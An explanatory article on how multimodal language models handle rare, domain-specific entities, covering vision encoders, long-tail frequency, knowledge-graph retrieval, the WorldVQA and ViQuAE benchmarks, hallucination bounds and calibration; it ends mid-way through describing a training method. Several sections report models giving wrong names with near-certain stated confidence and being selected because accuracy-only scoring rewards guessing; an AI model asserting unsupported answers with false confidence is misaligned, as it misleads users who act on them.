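# Multimodal language models on rare, domain-specific knowledge, and whether structured retrieval makes up for what they lack

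## What a multimodal model knows and what it can look up

A multimodal language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, and in some cases video or audio. A user can upload a photograph and get a written answer to a question about it. These models do well on things that are often pictured and described on the web, but much worse on an obscure species, a specialist's scan or a creature that exists in a single video game. Developers can let a model look up facts while it answers, in a collection of documents or a more organised store such as a knowledge graph. How much that helps depends on why the model got the answer wrong, which is rarely clear from the answer alone.

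### From pixels to words

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it converts into lists of numbers called embeddings. An image has to be converted into embeddings too. In the most common design, a separate neural network called a vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. An adapter (also called a projector or connector) turns those lists into embeddings the language model can process along with the words of the question. The adapter can be as small as a single linear layer, as in the Basque model described in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025).

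The models trained in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) divide an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches, and one of 448 by 448 into 1,024. If the mark that separates two species of moth covers only a few pixels and is lost at this stage, later stages cannot use it.

Multimodal models differ in how early they combine images and text. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, use the term late fusion for a model built from separately trained parts connected by an adapter. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes this as still the usual design, but one weakened by training the encoder and the language model on different data with different goals. In early fusion there is no separate encoder, and one network learns from image patches and text together from the start. Mid-fusion is between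 the two, with encoders feeding a backbone that handles text and images jointly. An and colleagues place Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 in this group and count them as "native". Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, reserve "native" for models trained on all kinds of input from the start, so the word's meaning varies between papers.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this affects performance. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage for late fusion. Brown and colleagues, who trained every component from scratch on common data and compared designs at equal total compute, found that an encoder helps. In one comparison, the model with an encoder averaged 44.4% on questions about images, against 39.0% for the model without one. Across sizes, the encoder-free design needed about three times the compute to catch up. Brown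 and colleagues suspect that the earlier study trained its encoder with too small a learning rate and that its averaged loss hid the difference in vision. They also found that an encoder trained from scratch along with the language model did as well as one pretrained separately. Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling model without an encoder but gave the successor, Inkling 2 Small, one with 292 million parameters.

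The 5.4-point gain was uneven across tasks. The encoder added 13 points on reading text and charts (38.2% against 25.2%) but less than one on the benchmark's knowledge questions (35.7% against 35.0%). This is only a hint about rare knowledge, because the models are small and the knowledge questions are general. But it fits the idea that how an image enters a model affects visual perception much more than knowledge.

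### Built-in knowledge and the long tail

Built-in knowledge is whatever a model can state from its trained weights alone, and it depends heavily on how often a fact appears in the training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted, for each test question, the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more of these documents, and the paper found that this link was causal, not just a correlation. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of that time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data.

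*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) notes that frequencies on the web are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few categories appear constantly and the great majority hardly ever appear. That majority is called the long tail. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) includes in it rare entities (particular things with names), niche expertise, low-resource languages and thinly documented history.

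Image data also has a long tail of rare subjects. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) sorted the thousand categories of the ImageNet photo collection by how often their names occur in the captions of a large training set. Recognition improved roughly with the logarithm of that count, so each doubling in frequency gave about the same gain. The relationship is loose, and some common categories still did badly. An entity's frequency in text can also be very different from its frequency in pictures. A minor composer may have a long biography online but only one surviving portrait. A model could then hold many facts about the composer but be unable to name the person in the portrait.

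In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, a language model trained only to predict the next word will state falsehoods at a rate of at least roughly the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't predict one from the others. The bound applies to the model before later training, which can teach it to say that it does not know. Later training often fails to do so, and according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, the typical failure on a rare subject is a fluent, false statement.

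### Retrieval and knowledge graphs

The obvious remedy is external knowledge, which the system supplies when the model answers. *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic form of retrieval. The system first splits a document collection into chunks and computes a vector for each, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the system ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's and adds the top few to the model's input, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that retrieval made accuracy less dependent on how often a fact had appeared in training.

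Retrieving chunks works less well when the answer is spread across several passages. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about how A relates to D, where the link runs through B and C. The search returns passages about A and D but misses those about B and C.

A knowledge graph stores those links explicitly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs Meet Multi-Modal Learning*, define it as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of statements. Each statement is a triple, either two entities joined by a relation or an entity with an attribute and its value. Here is a very small one, about two Chinese palaces:

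- Mukden Palace → located in → Shenyang
- Shenyang → located in → China
- Forbidden City → located in → Beijing
- Beijing → located in → China
- Mukden Palace → has image → a photograph of the palace

No single line gives the country of Mukden Palace, but a program can find it by following two of them. The last line makes the graph multimodal. A graph can hold the facts itself, as this one does, or index passages of ordinary text. Structured retrieval means any method that uses the graph's entities and relations rather than ranking passages by similarity alone.

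Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways to retrieve information from a knowledge graph. A lookup matches a string against the graph's labels, while a query retrieves everything that fits a pattern, such as all entities located in China. Both normally start from words, so when the input is a photograph, either the model has to name what it shows or the system has to compare it with stored pictures. *Learning to Search* (2026) describes an agent that answers directly when it can, searches by image when it cannot tell what the picture shows, and searches text when it recognises the subject but lacks the fact.

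### The chain behind an answer

Answering a question about a picture therefore takes several steps. The model must see the relevant details and name the entity. Then the model must recall the relevant fact or its retrieval system must find it, and the model must reason correctly from that fact to an answer. Finally, it should decide whether the answer is good enough to give. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) calls naming the entity "entity recognition" and producing the fact from memory "knowledge recall".

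An early error can make the rest of a model's answer wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a photograph of *Racta apella*, a butterfly of South and Central America. A model assigned it to the genus *Thymelicus* and therefore said that the likely species are common in Europe and parts of the Middle East.

Finding where a model went wrong takes extra questions. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) showed a model a photograph of Mukden Palace and asked which country it was in. The model answered "In Beijing", and when asked whether this was Mukden Palace, it said no, the Forbidden City, so it had named the wrong building. (Both palaces lead to China in the small graph above, so a model could make the same mistake, answer "China" and be marked correct.) With a photograph of a pale tussock moth, the model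 confirmed the species but still placed its origin on the East Coast of North America, when the moth is native to Asia and Europe. In cases like the moth, the researchers ask again with the name written into the question. If the answer is now right, the model had the fact but did not recall it from the picture; if it is still wrong, they class the fact as unknown.

Across four older open models, 51% to 64% of outcomes on plant and animal questions were classed as unknown facts, and only 6% to 26% as unrecognised entities. However, the recognition check was lenient. A model passed if it said yes to the true name and no to three random alternatives of the same broad type. Confirming that a moth is a pale tussock is much easier than naming it unaided, so in some of the cases classed as unknown facts, the model may well have been unable to name the plant or animal.

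Errors also occur after retrieval. *Learning to Search* describes a case in which the search returned the right evidence but the model still reasoned to a wrong answer.

Small losses add up along such a chain. Take an invented example: 1,000 photographs, each of a different rare moth, and the question of what its caterpillars eat. Suppose someone tests each step separately on all the moths, with the earlier steps done for the model. Naming (which here includes seeing) succeeds for 60%, retrieval for 80%, and correct use of the fact for 90%. The model always answers. Then it names 600 moths, the system finds the fact for 480 of those, and 432 answers come out right:

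0.60 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.432, or about 43%.

Perfect retrieval would raise this to 54%. Perfect naming, with retrieval left as it was, would raise it to 72%.

The multiplication assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. A moth with few photographs online probably also has few pages about it, so the steps would tend to fail on the same moths, and the true figure would be somewhat above 43%. The calculation also assumes that any failed step leads to a wrong answer. *STEM* (2026), which describes a system that answers text questions from a knowledge graph, reports right answers after failed retrieval in 7.34% of cases, largely because the model had already learned the fact in training. This should happen less often with rare subjects.

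This arithmetic raises the questions of which step fails when the subject is rare and which steps structured retrieval can repair. A graph is clearly relevant to the 80%. It might also raise the 60% if it stores pictures to compare against, or the 90% if facts in that form are easier to use, but we would need experiments to find out.

### Right, wrong and declined

Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, is only part of what a user needs to know. The wrong-answer rate is the share of all questions that it answers incorrectly, and abstention is declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Leaving aside partly correct answers, the three shares add up to 100%. Give two imaginary models the same ten questions:

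| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 20% |

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a knowledge graph, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both got 38.80% right, but Llama was wrong on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%.

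Published "hallucination rates" are not always comparable because their denominators vary. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide wrong answers by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which would give Model A a rate of 100% and Model B 33%. They report 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5, both with 39% accuracy. This means that Grok 4 answered about 39% of all questions wrongly, and GPT-5 about 49%.

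Kalai and colleagues point out that under plain accuracy scoring a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who select models by accuracy end up choosing ones that guess. They propose telling the model in advance the penalty for an error. If a wrong answer loses one point, Model A scores −2 and Model B +2. If it loses three, answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The scores then fall to −14 and −2, and a model that declined all ten questions would beat both with zero, though it would be useless. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini came fairly close to this, declining 67.6% of their questions on built-in knowledge and getting 16.0% right.

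A model can decline sensibly only if it has some measure of its own doubt. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that is mostly wrong can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is low. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* proposes using the SimpleQA benchmark to measure calibration, and WorldVQA measures models' confidence when naming rare entities.

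An answer is faithful if the evidence the system retrieved supports it. A faithful answer can still be false, as when a model mistakes *Racta* for *Thymelicus*, retrieves the entry on *Thymelicus* and repeats it exactly. If the model instead ignores a bad passage and answers correctly from memory, the answer is true but unfaithful. Cheng and colleagues tested separately how well models keep to a supplied document and how well they recall facts unaided. Claude 4.5 Opus scored higher than OpenAI's o3 at keeping to the document (62.1% against 36.2%) but lower at recall (30.6% against 57.1%).

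## The WorldVQA test of naming rare things

The *WorldVQA* benchmark tests naming alone. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) collected 3,500 pictures, each with a question about what it shows, and tested sixteen multimodal models on them. The team works at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, two of which are among the sixteen.

The sample questions in Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* ask for the name of a bird (chestnut shortwing), a video game character (Bayle the Dread), a logo (EgyptAir) and the exact model of a phone (iPhone 17 Pro). None asks for any further fact. The team also excluded questions that require arithmetic, several steps of reasoning or reading text in the picture. A low score on WorldVQA is therefore fairly clear evidence of trouble with naming, but the test can't show how many mistakes in ordinary use come from naming rather than recall.

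The questions cover nine categories: nature, geography, culture, objects, transport, entertainment, brands, sports and people. 36% of the questions are in Chinese. An answer has to be as specific as the reference answer, so a model that answers "dog" when shown a Bichon Frise gets no credit.

WorldVQA covers things from common to obscure, and its overall score is an average over all of them. Its other sample answers include generic terms such as "roll cage", "floor exercise" and "direct-mail advertisement".

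### Keeping out pictures the models have already seen

A model could do well on such a test if its training data included the same photographs with their captions. To prevent this, the team computed a vector for each picture with a network designed to detect copies, and compared it with the vectors of images in LAION and Common Crawl, two very large public collections of web data. They discarded any picture whose similarity to one of those images reached 0.95 (1 means identical vectors), and replaced it with a video screenshot of the same entity.

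This removes copies of a photograph but rightly leaves other photographs of the same bird in the training data, since the test is meant to show whether a model learned to recognize the bird from those. However, most developers do not publish their training data, and a search of public collections can't find copies in private ones.

Gemini 3 Pro was then given each question and its answer, and judged whether the picture alone supported that answer. Next, a person who had not seen the answer tried the question, and the team reviewed every mismatch by hand. Gemini 3 Pro also tops the results, and using it as a checker could have biased the set towards things it recognises if it rejected pictures it could not match to the answer. This effect is probably small because the model was given the answer.

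### What the models got right and wrong

The table gives results for half of the models. The last column is what remains of 100% after right answers and refusals.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 0.1% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% |
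| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 76.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 14.8% | 0.1% | 85.1% |

These figures leave out the people category because several commercial models refuse to identify anyone from a photograph. The refusals are a matter of policy and don't show whether the models could identify the person.

Gemini 3 Pro is ahead on accuracy, but Kimi K2.5 gave wrong names slightly less often. The two GPT models differ more, with GPT-5.2 correctly naming 3.5 percentage points more of the pictures than GPT-5.1 but misnaming 7.4 points more, because it declined to answer far less often. That makes GPT-5.2 the worse choice for someone who would act on a wrong name, despite its higher accuracy.

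GPT-5.1 got 29.3% of the questions it attempted right, almost the same as GPT-5.2 (29.5%) and well below Claude Opus 4.5 (38.1%). Zhou and colleagues' description of GPT-5.1 as answering only when certain is generous, given how often its answers were wrong.

No model in the study gave more right answers than wrong ones, so with a one-point penalty for each error, every model would score below zero.

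The "wrong" column overstates how many outright falsehoods the models produced. On nature questions they often gave a general word, such as "flower" for a particular species, which the grading counts as wrong even though it is true. A wrong guess also counts as wrong even when the model says it is unsure. The standard prompt calls for as much detail as possible and does not include the option to decline. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers were merely vague, so the share of false names is below the figures in the table by an unknown amount. The grader was a language model, but it agreed with human graders on 157 of 160 answers in a spot check.

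For each category, WorldVQA reports an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the questions a model attempted. When a model rarely declines to answer, the two accuracies are nearly equal, so the F-score is close to plain accuracy. Most models scored highest on sports and brands. Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.4 on sports, 47.2 on culture and 45.1 on nature.

Ten of the sixteen models did worst on entertainment, which covers films, series and games. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 29.0 there and Grok 4.1 Fast 11.4, while Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 48. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as "pop-culture savvy", which fits Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 much better than the others. They single out nature and culture as the weak areas and suggest that the web has more pictures of sports and brands. Nature was the worst of the eight categories for Kimi K2.5 (40.6)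 and GPT-5.2 (24.3), and culture was the worst for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

Such a wide gap on the same pictures suggests that what counts as rare depends partly on the developer. A game character might appear thousands of times in one company's training data and hardly at all in another's. Rarity also depends on when a model was trained, since one trained before the iPhone 17 Pro existed has no way to name it, however many pictures of it are online now.

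### Later models

Scores rose during 2026. In July, when it released Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) published results on a variant called WorldVQA ForceAnswer:

| Model | Right |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% |

Kimi does not define the variant, but the name suggests that the models had to answer every question. If so, the remaining answers were wrong, 43.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forcing an answer can only help accuracy, so part of the rise since the original results may come from this rule. It can't be a large part for models that rarely declined. GPT-5.2 declined 5.4% of the time, so it would have reached only 33.4% even if all those refusals had become right answers.

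Naming still lags far behind other visual skills. In the same set of results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.8% on MathVision, a test of math problems with pictures.

A few other models have also passed 50%. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists 58.1% for StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash, with 55.98% for Kimi K2.6 as a comparison, and 53.0% for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro. The test conditions probably differed, since Kimi K2.6 would be unlikely to beat its successor K3 by five points under the same ones. Some models may have been allowed to use tools, as a 49.4% score for a model from Meta is explicitly "with tools". If the tools include search, the test no longer measures built-in knowledge. By October 2026 the list had four ranked models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so there is little evidence of how those companies' newest models perform.

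### How much of the difficulty is built in

WorldVQA is hard partly because its makers selected hard questions. They ran five leading models, which they do not name, on every candidate question and dropped the ones that all five got right. They labelled each remaining question easy if more than three models got it right, medium if one or two did, and hard if none did. (These labels leave out questions that exactly three models got right, presumably because of an error in the write-up.) They then removed a random portion of the easy questions, leaving a final set that is 31.16% easy, 40.77% medium and 28.07% hard.

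Those percentages largely determine how the five screening models score on average. Four of the five got each easy question right, one or two got each medium question right, and none got a hard one. So their average accuracy on the final set has to lie between

0.3116 × 0.8 + 0.4077 × 0.2 = 0.33

and

0.3116 × 0.8 + 0.4077 × 0.4 = 0.41.

If the easy group also contains questions that three models got right, the lower end drops to 27%. None of the five models could score above about 72% unless its answers changed on a second attempt. The team openly, and reasonably, wanted a test with room for improvement. But the finding that no model reached 50% then reflects the filter as well as the models. With fewer easy questions removed, the same models could have scored above 50%.

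Scores depend heavily on which questions a test includes. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, named 17.5% of the entities on WorldVQA and 43.6% on SimpleVQA. For *WorldBench*, Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) sampled pictures from a taxonomy of thousands of visual concepts, and the best of 15 models scored 64.0%. This supports the idea that models struggle with the variety of the visual world, but WorldBench questions also require reasoning, so the score does not measure naming alone.

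Comparing models with each other on WorldVQA is safer than interpreting their absolute scores, because they all face the same questions. However, the five models used to screen the questions are at a disadvantage against models that weren't, because the hard questions are by definition ones those five failed.

### Whether the hard questions are about rare things

The better evidence in WorldVQA is that harder questions tend to be about rarer entities. Zhou and colleagues measured rarity by looking up the frequency rank of each entity's name in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a large collection of web images and captions. Names from the easy questions, and from the questions that all five models got right, cluster among the most frequent terms. Names from the medium questions are rarer, and those from the hard questions are rarer still.

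Filtering can't have created this pattern. The team removed easy questions at random, which changes the number of easy questions but not how common their subjects tend to be. The plot also includes the questions that were too easy for the final test.

The evidence is still weaker than Zhou and colleagues suggest. They show smoothed curves but give no correlation coefficient, so it's hard to say how strong the relation is or how many obscure things the models could name. They conclude that difficulty comes from scarce knowledge and not from factors such as ambiguous pictures, but a correlation can't establish that. Rare species are often hard to tell from their relatives, and a model could fail on them for that reason even after seeing plenty of pictures. The team had people recheck the hard questions, which addresses bad photographs and wrong labels but not close resemblance.

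How often a name appears in text is also a poor measure of how many pictures show the thing. One of the sample answers is the film *Your Name*, and those two words will appear in many captions that have nothing to do with the film. A model can also learn a lot about something from text without learning what it looks like. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could describe cultural concepts in words and recognise them in pictures. Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters in Gemma 3 added about 29 points on description but only 11 on recognition. For Qwen3-VL, going from 4 to 32 billion added 21 points on description and fewer than 2 on recognition. The correlation between describing a concept and recognising it was weak, from 0.16 to 0.37 depending on the model.

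The older frequency studies are stronger evidence than WorldVQA that rarity causes errors, especially the study on text that found a causal link. WorldVQA's results fit the pattern we would expect from those studies in newer and much larger models.

*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* offers another hint that the names are mostly missing from the models, rather than stored but not triggered by the picture. It trained two small models to look for distinctive visual details, such as the keys that identify a painted figure as Saint Peter. The training was meant to help the models use what they had already learned, and it excluded pictures of any entity that appeared in the tests. On WorldVQA it raised Qwen3.5-4B from 17.5% to 19.0% and Qwen3.5-9B from 20.5% to 22.3%. The gains would probably have been bigger if the models had known most of the names and just not looked closely, though the training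 method may also not work very well.

### Why rare facts lead to errors

Frequency studies show that models do badly on rare facts, but they don't explain why a model would give a wrong answer when it could give none. Kalai and his co-authors address this with the mathematical argument behind the example of birthdays that appear only once, which is set out in full in a 2025 OpenAI paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

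It starts from Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations belonging to kinds seen only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. If a naturalist records 1,000 moths in a season, and 200 of them belong to species recorded only once, the estimated chance that the next moth belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%.

In the birthday example, where 20% of birthdays appear once, we can therefore expect about 20% of later questions to be about people whose birthday was not in the data. The model can memorise a birthday it has seen once, but it has no basis for choosing among 365 dates for a birthday it has never seen.

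The theorem puts this as a lower bound on how often a model produces errors. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, *N* is the number of training examples, and *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to all answers above a small probability threshold with the total for those same answers in the training data. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small because, if the two totals differed, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that change.

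Take 100 million birthday statements, with *s* at 20% and δ at zero. The second term is 2/364, or 0.5%. The third is about 1.5%. So the model must err at least

20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%

of the time. With only a million statements the third term grows to nearly 12%, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. The familiar rule that errors at least match the share seen once is therefore only good for very large amounts of data. The same theorem also gives a limit in the other direction. There is a training method that produces a perfectly calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the larger example, so the bound is close to the best possible.

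All this assumes a deliberately simple setting. Each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way. The answers are random, equally likely, and independent of each other. The training data contain no false statements, and later questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Relaxing some of these assumptions makes the model do worse. For example, if the data contain false statements, the model can copy them. Relaxing independence can help, because a model that finds a pattern can work out answers it never saw.

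The bound also does not apply to facts that are repeated often. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), notes that the titles of published articles usually appear in many places. There is therefore no statistical reason for a model to invent them, and made-up references to articles must have another cause.

### The way out, and whether it works for pictures

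A model can avoid these errors completely by declining to answer. The 2025 paper gives the example of a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which responds "I don't know" to anything else. The theorem accounts for this with δ, which is large when a model declines much more often than its training text does. A large δ lowers the right-hand side of the formula, possibly below zero. So the theorem doesn't prove that language models must always make things up.

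The 2025 paper mentions in passing that the distribution a model learns may include multimodal inputs, but it illustrates its theorem about arbitrary facts entirely with text, so applying the theorem to naming things in pictures is an inference. The theorem fits naming well in one respect, because you can't tell from a bird's appearance that people call it a chestnut shortwing. A model that has never seen the name with a picture or a description has no way to work it out.

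In other respects the theorem fits poorly. It relies on counting how often the same question appears, but two photographs of a bird are never the same input. One would have to count entities instead, and decide when two pictures show the same one. A single captioned picture may also not be enough to recognise the bird from another angle. Models would then fail on things they had seen once or even several times, and the bound would be too low. However, related species resemble each other, so a model can often get the family right and miss only the species, which would explain why wrong names so often sound reasonable.

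The bound can't predict a score on WorldVQA because it assumes questions drawn in the same proportions as the training data, and the WorldVQA team deliberately chose questions that models get wrong. It does give a reason to expect that even a very capable model will make errors on rare things if it answers every question.

### Confidence

Declining only helps if the model can tell which names it is missing. Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking models for their best guess along with a confidence from 0 to 100%, with nothing to look up. (What models do when they can search and the search fails is a separate question.)

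WorldVQA groups the answers by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and gets 50 right, and gives 50 answers at 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gaps are 45 points and zero, and the expected calibration error is 45 × 100/150, or 30 points.

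Kimi K2.5 had the lowest calibration error, at 37.9%. Because the models were consistently overconfident, this means its confidence averaged around 84% while it answered about 46% of the questions correctly. The team also reports the slope of accuracy against confidence, which is ideally 1.0 and was 0.550 for Kimi K2.5. Dividing 46 by 84 gives almost the same number, so the slope may add little to the averages.

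Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of at least 95% on more than 85% of the questions, whether it was right or not. Its accuracy in the main test was 47.4%. Assuming it was about as accurate when asked for a confidence, at most 56% of these near-certain answers could be right (47.4/85), even if they included every right answer it gave. At least 44% of them were therefore wrong, so a user could not use that confidence to decide which names to check.

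The likely cause is the later stages of training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training data contain too few examples of uncertainty and that developers reward an assertive tone, but they tested neither idea. The 2025 OpenAI paper reproduces a comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. It also surveys ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". WorldVQA is better than most because it reports refusals separately, but its main score is also accuracy.

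GPT-5.1 was the only model that expressed low confidence to any real extent, and it also declined to answer most often. It is more than 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 in Zhou and colleagues' accuracy ranking, although the two gave wrong answers about equally often.

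## Naming errors and recall errors on ViQuAE

Unlike WorldVQA's questions, those in the ViQuAE dataset require a model to name the thing in the picture and then recall a fact about it, which makes it possible to separate naming errors from recall errors. In November 2026, Min, Kim and colleagues used ViQuAE in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* to sort the errors of four recent models, and concluded that naming is the main bottleneck. That holds fairly well for ViQuAE, but there are good reasons to doubt that it holds for obscure subjects.

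### Quiz questions with the name taken out

*ViQuAE, a Dataset for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering about Named Entities* (Lerner, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) adapts questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of quiz questions, by replacing the name in each question with a picture and a vague phrase such as "this man". One question shows Harold Macmillan and asks which constituency he represented as Prime Minister. Another shows the liner Queen Elizabeth 2 and asks the year of its maiden voyage. People make up 43% of the dataset, and the rest includes landmarks, organisations and products. The answer always appears on the entity's Wikipedia page.

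### Sorting the errors

The four models are Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each took the 1,257 ViQuAE test questions. For every wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read the full response and the name of the entity shown, and judged what the answering model had identified in the picture. If the answering model had settled on a different entity, the error counted as a naming error. On average, 76.3% of errors were naming errors.

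Min and colleagues then put the naming errors to the models again, with the entity's name in place of the picture. This time the models got 84.9% of them right. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all errors that the name would remove:

0.763 × 0.849 = 0.648, or about 65%.

Both numbers are averages over four models, so their product only approximates the average of the four models' products, though the difference is probably small. If the 65% applied to Qwen3.5-9B, which answered 55.9% of the questions correctly, having the name would raise its accuracy to about 84%.

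The true figure could be higher, because models sometimes recall a fact from a name but not from a picture, so the name might also fix some of the 23.7% of errors that did not involve a wrong name. It could also be lower, because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Some errors would disappear if the same question were asked again, and the study has no control for this. A bigger concern is that putting the name back produces something close to the original TriviaQA question. That question and its answer were public before any of the four models existed, so the models may have seen both in training. The 84.9% may therefore reflect how well the models know famous quiz questions more than how well they know facts in general.

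The sorting also relies on one language model, GPT-6 Luna, to interpret another's reasoning, and the paper reports no check against human judges. GPT-6 Luna could also label a case as one where the model never settled on an entity, and it is unclear how those cases were handled.

### Right facts without the right name

When Min and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to name the entities in the same pictures, it got 41.6% right. That is 14 percentage points below its score on the fact questions, which should be impossible if a model always had to name the entity before answering.

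Part of the explanation is that the fact questions contain hints. Lerner and colleagues note that the words "Prime Minister" cut the candidates for the Macmillan photograph from millions of people to a few hundred. Sometimes the words alone are enough. When a question asked which Russian city "this art museum" is in, a text search without the picture found Saint Petersburg. The best text-only search ranked a passage containing the answer first for 22.8% of the test questions, although some of those matches will be coincidences. The annotators tried to remove questions that gave too much away and discarded about 2,000 of 5,700, but they agreed only moderately on which ones to drop. *Cross-modal Retrieval for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (2024) reports that two later datasets, InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, were designed to have less of this textual bias.

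Someone who photographs a moth and asks what it eats gives the model far less information than a ViQuAE question does, so in this respect ViQuAE probably understates how much trouble naming causes.

### Adding a clue to the reasoning

Models sometimes misname things they know facts about. Min and colleagues compared reasoning that led to right and wrong names, and found that the successful reasoning often picked out one distinctive detail. In one example, a model looking at an aerial photograph of a campus described red-brick buildings and a white domed stadium and guessed the University of Northern Iowa. Reasoning that identified the stadium as the Carrier Dome led to the right answer, Syracuse University.

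To test this, the team took naming questions about pictures from ViQuAE and from PopVQA, which covers well-known people, landmarks, logos and paintings. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger OpenAI model, each picture with its answer and had it list possible clues. They dropped clues that weren't visible or that gave away the name, and kept only those that let GPT-6 Luna name the entity without seeing the picture. They then took reasoning that had ended in a wrong name, cut it off just before the first wrong guess, inserted a clue and let the model continue.

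Inserting the clue raised correct naming by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1. When inserted just after the wrong guess, the clue raised it by 7.2 points and the description lowered it by 0.7.

This is good evidence that the kind of detail matters more than the amount. But Min and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, to be sure that it had the necessary knowledge. The test therefore leaves out everything the model can never name, which could be most pictures of obscure species or minor game characters.

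The inserted clue also helps the models a lot. A stronger model wrote it while looking at the answer, and "Carrier Dome" is already the name of a landmark. The models can get from the clue to the name, but the result doesn't show whether they could have found the clue themselves.

### Training models to look for clues

The small gains on WorldVQA described earlier, for Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, came from training the models to find clues on their own. The training method, ClueRL, builds on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The model answers each training question eight times. Each response's score is its reward minus the average reward of the eight, divided by their standard deviation. Training then makes the words of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely.

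ClueRL computes a second score in the same way, based on whether the reasoning mentions a known clue, and applies it only to the words that state the clue:

bonus = λ × (average response length ÷ length of the clue text) × clue score

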